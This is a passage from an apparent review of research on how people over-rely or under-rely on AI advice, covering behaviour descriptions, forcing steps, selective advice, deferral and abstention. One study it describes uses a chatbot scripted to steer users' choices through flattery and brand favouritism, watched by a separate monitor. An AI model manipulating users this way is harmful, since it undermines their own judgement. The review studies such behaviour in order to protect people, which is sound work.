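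A single sentence at the right moment might teach people much of what onboarding does, in less time. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, call such sentences behaviour descriptions. They recommend keeping the descriptions short, saving them for common or serious failures, and making sure people can act on them. An example is a note that the model is right only 20% of the time on this type of review.

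They tested the idea with 225 people on three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and identifying birds. Participants worked without an AI, with an AI, or with an AI and descriptions. The AI was a mock-up that made 8 mistakes in 30 cases, 7 of them in two groups of 5 cases each. The descriptions appeared only on those 10 cases.

People with the AI and descriptions did significantly better than people without an AI on reviews and birds, but not on satellite images, where people were already about 90% accurate. That comparison mixes the benefit of the descriptions with the benefit of the AI. Overall accuracy was not significantly higher with the descriptions than with the AI alone in any task. With about 25 people in each condition, the study could have missed a modest effect.

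The results for particular groups of cases are more informative. Descriptions led people to correct the AI's errors on two similar species of woodpecker, which they could tell apart unaided but got wrong when they followed the AI without a description. On reviews, the descriptions did not improve accuracy in the groups they described. Because a review is either genuine or fake, when the AI is right only 20% of the time, choosing the opposite answer would be right 80% of the time. People apparently did not infer this, and telling them to choose the opposite answer might have worked better than giving them a percentage. Cabrera and colleagues also found signs that people relied on the AI more in cases without a description, perhaps because they now thought it failed only in the cases described. Ratings of trust did not change.

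### The record on similar cases

An alternative that needs no written description is to show people how often the AI has been right on past cases like the current one. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for doctors, based on an experiment with 272 people in which showing the AI's record on similar cases improved decisions but stating its overall accuracy did not.

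*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), the original report of that experiment, supports a weaker conclusion. The participants were members of the American public, not doctors, and they guessed whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year. After ten practice cases, they judged 40 for a bonus and learned after each one whether they had been right. One group had no AI. The other four had the same AI, which was right 80% of the time, but differed in what they were shown with its answer.

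| What participants saw | Average score, % correct |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0 |
| AI's answer only | 79.0 |
| Answer and overall accuracy | 79.6 |
| Answer, overall accuracy and record on similar cases | 81.5 |
| Answer and confidence score | 82.5 |

People who saw an ordinary confidence score did at least as well as people who saw the record. Both groups scored significantly higher than people without an AI, but the researchers collected that last group's data separately, so the fairer comparison is with people who saw only the AI's answer. People who saw the record scored 2.5 points higher than those who saw only the answer. That difference is about one and a half standard errors and could easily be chance.

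The 2025 results cast doubt on another claim by Gurney and colleagues, that the record was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The researchers chose the AI's errors so that about half came with a misleadingly high figure and the rest with a suitably low one. When the figure was misleadingly high, the odds that people followed the wrong answer were about 1.9 times as high with the record as with the answer alone, and 2.8 times as high with a confidence score. At best, the record did less harm than the confidence score, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the figure was suitably low, the record cut the odds of following the wrong answer by about 45%.

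How useful such a record is depends on which cases count as similar. Behzad and colleagues grouped cases with a decision tree, a set of branching yes-or-no questions, which they trained to predict when the AI would be wrong. Its predictions were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They trained the tree on the same data as the AI, which was right on 90% of those cases but only 80% of new ones. Mozannar and colleagues (2023) warn against this because an AI looks more accurate than it is on cases it has learned from.

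Showing users the similar cases themselves would let them judge the resemblance. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports that such examples reduced over-reliance and helped people and the AI do better together than either did alone, while explanations that listed influential features did neither.

### Telling people about limitations

If nobody has mapped the AI's errors, a designer can still describe its known weaknesses. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 418 members of the public in the UK, who rated an AI's predictions about 15 skin lesions. The study used five different introductions to what the AI could do. One had no examples, one had examples of confident predictions, one had examples of unconfident predictions, and one had an example of each. The fifth had both kinds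 and also showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction for the same lesion.

The researchers also divided the lesions into five sets on which the AI's accuracy differed, and assigned each participant to one set. They measured calibration as the gap between a participant's ratings and the AI's performance, using each of six performance measures separately.

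Only the introduction that disclosed limitations had a dependable effect, and only on ratings of individual predictions. Its effect on a general trust questionnaire disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between participants. Even the effect on individual predictions, compared with the introduction without examples, appeared on only three of the six measures for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy. The disclosure also did not clearly outperform the introduction that had both examples but no warning about distorted images, so the warning may not explain the whole effect.

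The set of lesions explained 31% of the variation in calibration for trust in individual predictions and 33% for estimated accuracy, while the introduction added about 3%. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed how well the AI was doing, but much of it has a simpler explanation. If everyone rated every prediction at 70 out of 100, people whose AI was right 70% of the time would look perfectly calibrated and people whose AI was right 50% of the time would be 20 points off, even though nobody had noticed how accurate their AI was. The set of lesions explained only 6.4% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

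Calibration also didn't improve over the 15 cases. Participants never found out the true diagnoses, so they had little to learn from. Because they also made no diagnoses of their own, the study can't show whether a disclosure would change how people use the AI's advice.

### Practice with AI failures

People may take an AI failure more seriously after experiencing it than after only reading about it. Mozannar and colleagues (2021) describe an earlier study in which seven handpicked examples made people better at detecting when an AI would fail at answering questions about images. *Knowing About Knowing* cites Chiang and colleagues' finding that a brief session on how models can do worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance on the models for such data. Merely looking at examples of a model's weak predictions seems to do less. In the skin-lesion study, it made no difference whether the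 examples showed confident or unconfident predictions.

Practice that includes deliberate failures has to show people what kinds of mistakes to expect without misleading them about how often mistakes happen. *Knowing About Knowing* used a four-question logic tutorial in which the AI got two questions wrong, but the AI got only a third of the questions wrong before and after the tutorial. Anyone who took the tutorial as a fair sample would have estimated the AI's accuracy at 50% instead of 67%. A designer can choose failures for their teaching value and still state the true error rate beside them. Inserting test cases with known answers into real work can continue the practice after training ends.

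### Teaching people their own accuracy

To decide when to follow an AI's advice, people need to know how reliable they are themselves, as well as how reliable the AI is. Suppose an AI is right on 70% of one kind of question and a person on 55%. If the person thinks they are right on 80%, they will reject the AI's advice even if they know its accuracy exactly.

The tutorial in *Knowing About Knowing* was mainly meant to correct the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who are poor at a task to overestimate how well they do it. The 249 participants answered six logic questions with AI advice and guessed how many they had got right, then answered four more, then another six. After answering the middle four, the tutorial groups saw the correct answers and an explanation of why any wrong choice was wrong.

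People who overestimated themselves relied on the AI too little, as expected. The tutorial made people's estimates of their own scores more accurate, but overall it did not significantly improve their reliance on the AI or their accuracy on the questions. Overestimators relied on the AI more appropriately after the tutorial, but people who had underestimated themselves relied on it less appropriately and got fewer questions right. The researchers suggest that underestimators came to think they were better than the AI after learning how well they had done. Seeing the AI fail on half the tutorial questions may have encouraged this belief.

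Part of this pattern could also be regression to the mean. Some people who overestimated their score on six questions were just unlucky on those six, and would tend to do better on the next six without any teaching. Likewise, people who underestimated their score because they got lucky would tend to do worse. Still, the result is a good reason not to give everyone the same lesson about overestimating themselves.

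A person's general level of skill is also too coarse a guide for individual decisions. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tried to improve people's confidence in each answer. They measured how well confidence matches accuracy by grouping answers with similar stated confidence and calculating

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

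If someone gives ten answers at 90% confidence and ten at 60%, and gets six right in each group, they are overconfident by 0.3 in the first group and well calibrated in the second. Their calibration error is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

Ma and colleagues compared three ways to reduce this error in a task without an AI. People either considered the opposite of their answer, thought of their answer as a bet, or got feedback on how well their confidence had matched their accuracy. Considering the opposite and getting feedback both brought confidence closer to accuracy. But people found considering the opposite more demanding and liked it less, so feedback is the more practical choice where the right answers are available.

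In a further experiment with AI advice, calibrating people's self-confidence improved their accuracy and reduced under-reliance, but did not reduce over-reliance. This would make sense if calibration mostly lowered people's confidence. People who become less sure of their own answers are readier to accept good advice, but to recognise bad advice they still need to know where the AI fails.

### When lessons go out of date or mislead

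An error region describes one version of an AI, so an update can make the lesson harmful. Even an update that raises overall accuracy may introduce mistakes in cases the AI used to get right. Suppose an update makes the AI in the earlier example right in 80 of 100 unusual disagreements, up from 30. Someone who still ignores the AI in these cases, as they learned to, would then get 20 right instead of 70.

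Cabrera and colleagues propose issuing new descriptions with each new model. Someone then has to repeat the tests at every update, and users have to unlearn the old rule as well as learn the new one. None of the onboarding experiments changed the AI after the teaching, so they did not test how hard this relearning is. Fixing a known failure would avoid the need to teach people about it, but Cabrera and colleagues note that repairs often need data that is expensive to collect, and that developers report fixing one problem and then finding the model failing somewhere else.

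Lessons can also go out of date because the user changes. The 2021 method assumes that experts' skill stays fixed, but a novice who improves may become more accurate than the AI in a region where the lesson was to follow it. The 2023 method built its traffic-light regions from the pooled answers of 25 people, so a rule could be right for most users but wrong for someone unusually good or bad at the task.

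Selected examples can also mislead, because people cannot easily tell whether the selection was fair. Mozannar and colleagues warn in the 2021 paper that someone who fabricated the AI's answers during teaching could make workers learn any rule, including one to rely on the AI where the stakes are high. A seller who wants customers to use a product more could get much the same effect by showing them a run of real successes. An organisation that buys an AI system can protect itself by choosing the teaching cases from its own records, keeping them separate from the AI's training data, and checking the resulting rules on further cases before teaching them.

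## Making people think before they accept an answer

Mozannar and colleagues found that people who know where an AI fails don't always use that knowledge when they see its answer. A cognitive forcing function works at the moment of decision, for example by making the user answer a question or wait before they can go on. Most kinds don't require knowing where the AI fails, so a designer can add them to a new system on its first day.

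The idea comes from medicine and aviation. Examples include checklists, a pause before a diagnosis becomes final, and a requirement that the doctor first rule out an alternative. The idea draws on psychologists' distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Experts think fast most of the time because it usually works, and the extra step should switch them to slow thinking before a mistake gets through.

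The medical evidence is mixed. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, cite studies in which steps like these improved diagnoses more than teaching doctors about bias did. But O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, found no benefit from a checklist called SLOW. It prompted people to ask whether they were sure, what they might have missed, whether the opposite could be true and what the worst case was. Doctors and medical students who used it solved an average of 2.8 out of ten cases, and those who didn't solved 3.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who tried the checklist in separate interviews liked it and felt it made them more thoughtful.

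That trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, since it had 76 usable participants and the researchers had wanted about 168. The checklist also may not have slowed anyone down, since both groups took about the same time. O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether people simply clicked through it.

### What the user has to do

Researchers have tried five main kinds of forcing step with AI advice.

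| Step | What the user does | What it should interrupt | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first | Commits to an answer, then sees the AI's and may revise | Anchoring, the pull of the first answer a person sees | The time for a full unaided attempt at every case |
| Wait | Sits through a delay before the advice appears | Accepting advice before forming a view | The same delay in easy cases as in hard ones |
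| Ask for the advice | Presses a button to see it | Reading the advice by default | One click, plus the good advice that some people never ask for |
| Work from a hint | Completes the AI's reasoning to reach its answer | Copying the answer | Effort, which people can avoid by ignoring the advice |
| Question the plan | Answers a question about the steps the AI proposes | Judging a draft by how well it reads | Time, and the work of writing a good question for each plan |

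Participants in the judge-advisor experiments also answer first, so even the comparison group goes through a forcing step, and the results show what a second step adds. Ordinary chatbot users usually see the AI's answer straight away and may rely on it more heavily than participants. Answering first can also cause under-reliance if people become attached to their own answer, as Schemmer and colleagues suspected.

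Letting people ask for advice may also make them more open to it. Buçinca and colleagues point to evidence that unrequested advice can provoke resistance when it contradicts what someone already thinks.

A partial explanation is a hint that leaves gaps for people to fill in, but it still leads to the AI's answer, unlike a design in which the AI only asks questions. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) describes two experiments, in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected short texts. The AI's suggestion came with a full explanation, part of one, or none. People who saw a partial explanation followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw none, but more than people who saw a full one, which gave them everything they needed to check the answer.

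### The first experiment with AI advice

Buçinca and colleagues introduced forcing functions to AI advice in an experiment with 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient whose removal would cut the most carbohydrate, and then chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and showed how each would change the carbohydrate and the flavour. It identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. In the others, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing a different one.

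Each participant used two versions of the interface. Some versions showed the advice immediately, with or without a note when the AI was uncertain. In others, people had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or press a button to see the advice.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time if they saw the advice immediately and 48% of the time with a forcing step. The share who picked the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%, but was 49% among people who had no AI for the same meals. The three forcing steps did not differ significantly.

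Across all the meals, people picked the right ingredient 56% of the time without a forcing step and 57% with one. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so a rise of 19 percentage points on those should have raised the overall figure by almost 5 points. Since it rose by only 1, people must have done worse when the AI was right, falling from about 72% correct to about 67%. This is a rough calculation from rounded averages, and the fall could be partly chance. But we would expect such a fall if the forcing steps made people doubt good advice as well as bad.

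Buçinca and colleagues also concluded that people disliked the designs that worked best. The average ratings support this only weakly, because people found the interfaces with forcing steps more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64) but did not like or trust them significantly less. The main evidence is that people who liked and trusted their system less did better when the AI was wrong. This is a correlation, though, and noticing the AI's mistakes may have led those people to like and trust it less.

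The researchers also used a questionnaire on how much people enjoy demanding thought to see who benefited. Completely correct decisions on the AI's failures rose from 2% to 11% among high scorers and from 3% to 6% among low scorers, though the smaller rise could be chance. The two groups gained about equally on the simpler question of which ingredient to remove. High scorers liked and trusted the forcing steps less.

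### A disclaimer, highlighted words and an unfinished answer

The meal experiment provided little evidence about under-reliance. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) measured how often people followed good advice and how often they followed bad advice. They recruited 400 people to answer two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o (an OpenAI model from 2024) and answered again. The researchers made good and bad advice about equally common.

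One group saw plain advice, with a recommendation and an explanation. The other three saw altered versions:

- The disclaimer was a sentence at the end that reminded people to verify the information and adapt it to their problem.
- The highlighting marked words that the model had been unsure about when it produced them. Words with a probability below about 61% were pink, and those below about 37% were a stronger red.
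- The implicit answer gave the argument for an option without naming it, or a calculation without its last step.

The table shows how often people followed the advice when it disagreed with their first answer. For the jars, following means moving more than halfway to the AI's figure. Advice counts as good if following it would have improved the person's answer. The ratio is the share of good advice followed divided by the share of bad advice followed, so a ratio of 1 means people followed good and bad advice at the same rate.

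| Version of the advice | Logic: good / bad followed | Ratio | Jars: good / bad followed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% / 56% | 1.17 | 80% / 61% | 1.32 |
| Disclaimer | 71% / 44% | 1.62 | 74% / 53% | 1.38 |
| Highlighted words | 52% / 38% | 1.35 | 80% / 58% | 1.37 |
| Implicit answer | 58% / 37% | 1.54 | 45% / 45% | 1.01 |

On the logic questions, people followed bad advice less often with all three versions. With highlighting and the implicit answer, they also followed good advice less often, although those drops could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio, and only on the logic questions.

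Dividing the share of good advice people follow by the share of bad advice they follow can make an intervention look effective when it only reduces reliance. Someone who follows 20% of good advice and 10% of bad advice has a ratio of 2, even though they reject most of the good advice. The disclaimer also does well on the difference between the two shares, which it widened from 10 percentage points to 27.

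Even so, the evidence for disclaimers is weak. The researchers made 12 comparisons of ratios, testing each of three altered versions against the plain one once on the logic questions and three times on the jars, using different definitions of following. Among that many comparisons, one result that only just passes the usual threshold could easily occur by chance. That result also comes from just two logic questions. None of the altered versions significantly changed accuracy. Across all four groups, people got 36.0% of the logic questions right alone and 46.1% after advice. They would have reached 62.1% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's.

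The implicit answer did badly on the jars. People had to finish the calculation to find out what the AI recommended, and many apparently decided this wasn't worth the effort. The share of good advice they followed fell from 80% to 45%, and they followed bad advice just as often. That fall was not statistically significant, but there was a significant fall, from 91% to 67%, under a looser definition that counted any movement towards the AI's figure. People also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first answer, as those who saw the plain version.

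The extra thought didn't reliably make people better judges of their own decisions either. On the logic questions, people across all four groups combined gained more confidence when they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they had chosen correctly. The disclaimer helped a little by reducing the confidence people gained after following bad advice. Highlighting lowered people's ratings of the AI's accuracy and helpfulness without clearly improving their choices.

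### Questions about the AI's plan

An AI often shows the user a plan before it drafts a long document. Checking the plan can be quicker than checking every sentence of the draft, but people may accept a plausible plan as readily as a plausible answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about the plan would help. In their study, 214 participants from the UK and the US reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had produced for five writing tasks.

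The first task, writing a short library notice, was a warm-up. The other four were analysing product reviews, writing a persuasive essay, reorganising council minutes and summarising news. The researchers planted an error in three of the plans and let it carry over into the draft. The plan for the product reviews had a wrong step, the plan for the minutes lacked an essential step, and the plan for the news summary included irrelevant steps.

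Participants read the plan and the draft and rated how ready the work was to use. One group then just pressed a button to continue. A second group picked a step in the plan and said what the AI must have assumed in proposing it, choosing from a list or writing their own answer. A third group picked the most critical step and said what would happen if it changed or failed. A fourth group answered both kinds of question. Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback for the AI. The researchers counted it as over-reliance when participants accepted flawed work in their feedback.

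Over-reliance was lowest among people who answered the questions about assumptions and highest among those who answered the "what if" questions. The difference between these two groups was the only significant one. The experiment therefore shows that the questions about assumptions worked better than the "what if" questions, but not that either kind, or both together, worked better than no questions.

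The assumption questions achieved this without making the tasks significantly more demanding. People found them easier than answering both kinds of question, but rated the combination most helpful. They also rated the "what if" questions slightly more helpful than the assumption questions, though that difference could be due to chance. As with the doctors who enjoyed the SLOW checklist, people's opinions were not a good guide to what improved their decisions.

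The two kinds of question may have had different effects because they direct people's attention to different things. A bad step in a plan often depends on a false assumption, such as that the AI has information nobody gave it, so asking about assumptions directs people toward the error. Asking what would happen if the step failed presupposes that the step belongs in the plan. People also have to imagine the consequences for the rest of the plan, which one person in a separate set of interviews called "more mental work than I expected".

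One analysis by Ghosh and colleagues contradicts their main results. A statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks estimates the accuracy of the group given assumption questions at 33%, the lowest of the four groups, compared with 52% for the group without questions. The model also estimates that people were more accurate on flawed work than on sound work, the opposite of what the raw data show. Both reversals would make sense if the model was predicting mistakes instead of correct judgements. In that case, the analysis would strengthen the evidence for assumption questions, but the researchers do not resolve the conflict, so the advantage of these questions remains provisional.

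### Whether friction lowers all reliance

The central objection to forcing functions is that they make advice more work to accept, so people accept less of it, right or wrong. The general warning in the 200-case example had this effect, and the person got fewer answers right.

Much of the evidence fits the objection. In the meal experiment, forcing steps apparently hurt people's results when the advice was good nearly as much as they helped when it was bad. In the logic task, highlighting cut the share of bad advice that people followed by 18 percentage points and the share of good advice by 14. In the jar task, the implicit answer put people off good advice more than bad.

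How much this matters depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose people disagree with an AI on 100 logic questions and respond to its advice as they did in the experiment by Bo and colleagues. If the AI is right in 50 of those disagreements, highlighting leads people to reject 9 more pieces of bad advice and 7 more pieces of good advice. If it is right in 80, they reject about 4 more bad pieces and 11 more good ones. Some of the bad advice would have done no harm, since it would only have replaced one wrong answer with another. Experiments that supply wrong advice half the time therefore make friction look more useful than it would be with an accurate AI.

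Relying less on AI overall can still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does far more damage than rejecting a right one. A pharmacist who double-checks ten correct doses to catch a dangerous one has probably used the time well. But the benefit comes from the extra checking, so it would disappear if people rejected the AI's answers without checking them.

The best evidence against the objection comes from the disclaimer and the assumption questions. On logic questions, people who saw the disclaimer followed bad advice less often, without following good advice any less often. People who answered the assumption questions were the least likely to accept flawed work and the least likely to reject sound work, although the differences in rejecting sound work could be due to chance. Neither result is firm, but both steps took little effort, and the assumption questions also pointed people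 to where they might find an error.

Making people put in effort does not seem to help on its own. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot. The researchers had scripted the chatbot to steer people's choices, for instance by flattering them or favouring a brand. Without protection, people went along with the steering 71.7% of the time. This fell to 53.7% when a separate monitor displayed a warning as the steering happened. Another group had to write a reply to the same warning, and they did not behave detectably differently from people without protection.

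The researchers suggest that writing a reply may have used up attention that people needed to examine the chatbot's message, but they did not measure attention. With only 30 people in each group, they could also have missed a moderate benefit. Every choice they measured came after an attempt to steer it, so the result doesn't show whether the simple warning would also have made people less likely to follow honest advice.

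### Habituation and long-term use

These effects all come from short sessions. The meal experiment took about 15 minutes, the experiment with the logic questions and jars about 10, and the writing tasks about an hour. Someone who uses an AI at work might face the same forcing step thousands of times. Bo and colleagues warn that a fixed disclaimer may stop working in long-term use because of alarm fatigue, the tendency to ignore warnings that are usually unfounded. They suggest varying the disclaimers or showing them only when errors are particularly likely.

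Phone notifications are a rough comparison for disclaimers on AI answers. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) reports that the share of people who click on notifications built from a fixed template typically falls by 15–25% over 30 days. In one system, engagement after four weeks was 18% higher with messages that a language model kept rewording than with templates. But clicking on a notification is much easier than checking an answer, so new wording might keep people reading a disclaimer without making them verify anything.

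To find out whether a forcing step wears off, researchers have to separate its first effect from the effect of getting used to it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) does this for decision-support algorithms. At any time *t*,

total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect.

The same division can apply to a forcing step. Suppose it reduces acceptance of wrong advice by 16 points among people who are new to it, but by only 4 points among people who have used it for three months. The immediate effect is −16 points, the total effect after three months is −4, and the habituation effect is the difference, +12. Measuring the habituation effect requires comparing new and experienced users at the same point in time, because the AI or the mix of cases may have changed over the three months.

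Habituation can also help, because with practice people might give in to the algorithm more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong. Their decisions could then improve even if the overall rate at which they follow it stays the same. A long-term study that recorded only that rate would miss the improvement, and could also miss a decline.

Experience alone may not teach people how far to trust AI agents, so forcing steps may still be needed. Some expect users to learn this as they did with search engines, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, often as part of a long plan already under way. This difference also makes habituation a greater danger, since a user who has to approve every action has many chances to learn to approve without reading.

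Buçinca and colleagues propose using the most effective forcing steps only in the small fraction of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. Users would then be interrupted less often and lose less time. To pick those cases, a system would need a signal such as the AI's uncertainty or evidence that the user trusts the AI too much. If it used only the AI's uncertainty, it would miss the errors that the AI makes with confidence.

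## Giving less advice, or advice of another kind

Forcing steps still depend on the user to catch the AI's mistakes. Designers can reduce this dependence by changing what the AI contributes. It might give no advice on some cases, decide others by itself, or offer evidence, criticism or questions instead of an answer.

### Showing advice only where it should help

Selective advice means showing the AI's answer only when it is expected to improve the person's decision. The system estimates how accurate the person would be with and without the answer. If people get 70% of a certain kind of case right on their own but 62% right after seeing the AI's answer, the system should withhold the answer in such cases.

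Suppose there are 100 such cases, all yes-or-no questions, and the person and the AI disagree on 40. The AI is right in 15 of those and the person in 25. Without advice, people would get 70 of the 100 right. If they accept 6 of the 15 good pieces of advice and 14 of the 25 bad ones, they finish with 70 + 6 − 14 = 62 right answers, so the system should withhold the AI's answer. If they accept 12 good pieces and only 5 bad ones, they finish with 77, so the system should show it. The AI is right 60% of the time in both versions, so the system has to predict how people will use the advice as well as how accurate it is.

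Noti and Chen (2022) built a simpler version in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, for a task in which people estimate the risk that a defendant will break the terms of pretrial release. An existing algorithm also estimated this risk. Noti and Chen trained a second program, the advising policy, on 6,250 estimates that 250 people had made without the algorithm's help. It learned to predict whether the algorithm's estimate would be closer to the real outcome than the person's, using the defendant's description and both estimates. The person gives an estimate first. If the policy predicts that the algorithm's estimate is closer, the person sees that estimate and can revise their own. Otherwise the person's first estimate stands.

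They tested the policy on 1,096 online workers, who each judged 50 defendants. The outcome is 1 if there was a violation and 0 if there was none. The linear score is 1 minus the distance between the estimate and the outcome, and the quadratic score is 1 minus the square of that distance. Timing is the share of cases in which the system was right to show or withhold the algorithm's estimate.

| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Timing right | Linear score | Quadratic score |
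|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 52.5% | 0.560 | 0.719 |
| Always, after their own | 42.0% | 0.578 | 0.770 |
| At random | 58.4% | 0.578 | 0.755 |
| When the policy chose | 74.1% | 0.622 | 0.781 |
| Whenever it was in fact closer | 100% | 0.653 | 0.825 |

The policy beat constant advice by 0.044 on the linear score and 0.011 on the quadratic one. The quadratic score is the better guide because people do best on it by stating the risk they believe is right. On the linear score, someone who thinks the risk is 30% does best by saying zero. People with constant advice almost stopped giving estimates of zero, apparently because the algorithm never gave them, while people with the policy gave them 11% of the time. The algorithm alone scored about 0.60 on the linear score and 0.80 on the quadratic one, so people with the policy beat it only on the linear score.

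People were also more likely to follow advice when they saw it less often. The policy showed the algorithm's estimate in 37% of cases. When that estimate differed from their own, people adopted the exact estimate 73.5% of the time under the policy, compared with 30.5% when they always saw it. Better timing doesn't explain all of this, because people who were shown the estimate in random cases adopted it 68.3% of the time. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect. It makes good advice more useful, but presumably also makes mistaken advice more harmful.

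The policy also changed which mistakes people made. If an estimate above 30% counts as high risk, people under the policy wrongly flagged 22.9% of the defendants who kept to their terms, compared with 38.0% under constant advice. But they missed 51.4% of the defendants who broke their terms, up from 41.8%. Whether this tradeoff is an improvement depends on how a court weighs the two mistakes.

Because the policy only predicts whose estimate will be closer, it can show good advice to someone who will ignore it. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) describes an algorithm that also uses a person's past decisions to estimate whether they will accept the advice. It withholds advice when the chance of acceptance is below 50%, and its training penalizes each disagreement because a person needs time to reconcile the advice with their own view.

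### Sending each case to the person or the AI

If nobody has to react to advice, the system doesn't need to predict the reaction. *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026) describes learning to defer, in which a model learns when to make a prediction and when to pass the decision to a human expert. Ideally, each case goes to whichever is more likely to be right. A model can also abstain, which requires even less information.

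| Method | What the system must estimate for each case | What happens when the AI gives no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Selective advice | The person's accuracy with the AI's answer and without it | The person's own answer stands |
| Learning to defer | The accuracy of the AI and of the person, each working alone | The person decides |
| Abstention | The AI's accuracy | The user looks elsewhere, guesses or gives up |

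Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested a simple form of routing at Google DeepMind. The task was to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. An AI checker with a search engine judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of its verdicts that agreed. The checker was right on 87.7% of sentences, and a majority vote of several human ratings was right on 80.6%.

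The researchers kept the AI's verdict wherever its confidence was above 62% and sent the other 280 sentences to people. People were right on 71.3% of those sentences, and the AI on 60.5%. Because those sentences made up only 15% of the set, this advantage of about 11 points raised overall accuracy by just 1.6 points, to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it worked best on these same sentences, so the result slightly overstates the benefit, but a range of other thresholds also gave higher accuracy than the AI alone.

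A system should leave only a limited number of cases to people. In a study of matching patients to places, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (2025) found that results improved as the algorithm left more patients to people, up to 18, and then declined, perhaps because people had too much to keep in mind. The most skilled participants did better making all the decisions themselves than sharing them with the algorithm, so a routing rule built for the average person can underuse an expert.

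Users can also decide when an AI gets to answer. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams with AI teammates. On some questions an AI could answer for the whole team, which lost points if the answer was wrong, but the team could mute the AI for the rest of the game. The researchers estimate that muting raised the scores of eight of the nine teams. But 73% of the mutes came later than ideal, often after the AI had already lost points. Teams had to judge the AI's reliability from its record alone, because they couldn't see the answer it was about to give.

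### When the model declines to answer

A general-purpose chatbot usually knows little about its user's ability, so it can only judge its own chance of being right and decline when that is low. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models fail to decline. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, the hallucination rate is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

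The rate excludes correct answers, so it shows how often a model guesses when it cannot answer correctly. In late 2026, the lowest rate on the firm's list was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon.

A lower hallucination rate doesn't always mean more reliable answers. Suppose one model knows the answers to 900 of 1,000 questions, guesses wrongly on 60 of the other 100, and declines to answer the rest. Another knows 400, guesses wrongly on 60 of the other 600, and also declines the rest. If the rate is the share of unknown questions that a model answers wrongly, it is 60% for the first model and 10% for the second. Yet about 6% of the first model's answers are wrong, compared with 13% of the second's. Other tests may define the rate differently, and developers can revise their own figures. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that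 OpenAI's launch page for its model GPT-6 Astra gave a rate of 4.2% and, a few hours later, 2%.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero when the test began. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 67. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, so it must answer about 12% incorrectly, which is more than half of the remaining 21%.

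How readily a model should decline depends on the cost of a mistake. If a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs *k* points and declining costs nothing, the model should answer when its chance *p* of being right satisfies

*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*).

The net score sets *k* at 1, so a model gains by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. If a mistake harms a user four times as much as a right answer helps, that user would want the model to answer only when it is at least 80% sure.

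Abstention makes the remaining answers safer to follow, even for a user who accepts all of them. But it doesn't help users tell which of those answers are wrong, and like a confidence score, it misses the model's confident mistakes. Users may also check less after seeing a model decline, just as people in the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues seemed less careful with cases that had no warning. A refusal protects only users who then look elsewhere or leave the question open, and people seldom do either when AI is available. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) found that access to AI nearly eliminated people's willingness to decline to answer.

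Abstention also doesn't account for what the user knows. A model with 55% confidence would not answer under the 80% rule, even though its answer could help a user who would be right only 30% of the time without it.

### How people read silence

Simulations of these methods usually assume that when the AI gives no advice, people decide as they would without it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians, who chose treatments for hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Common causes of this condition are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and a patient can have several at once.

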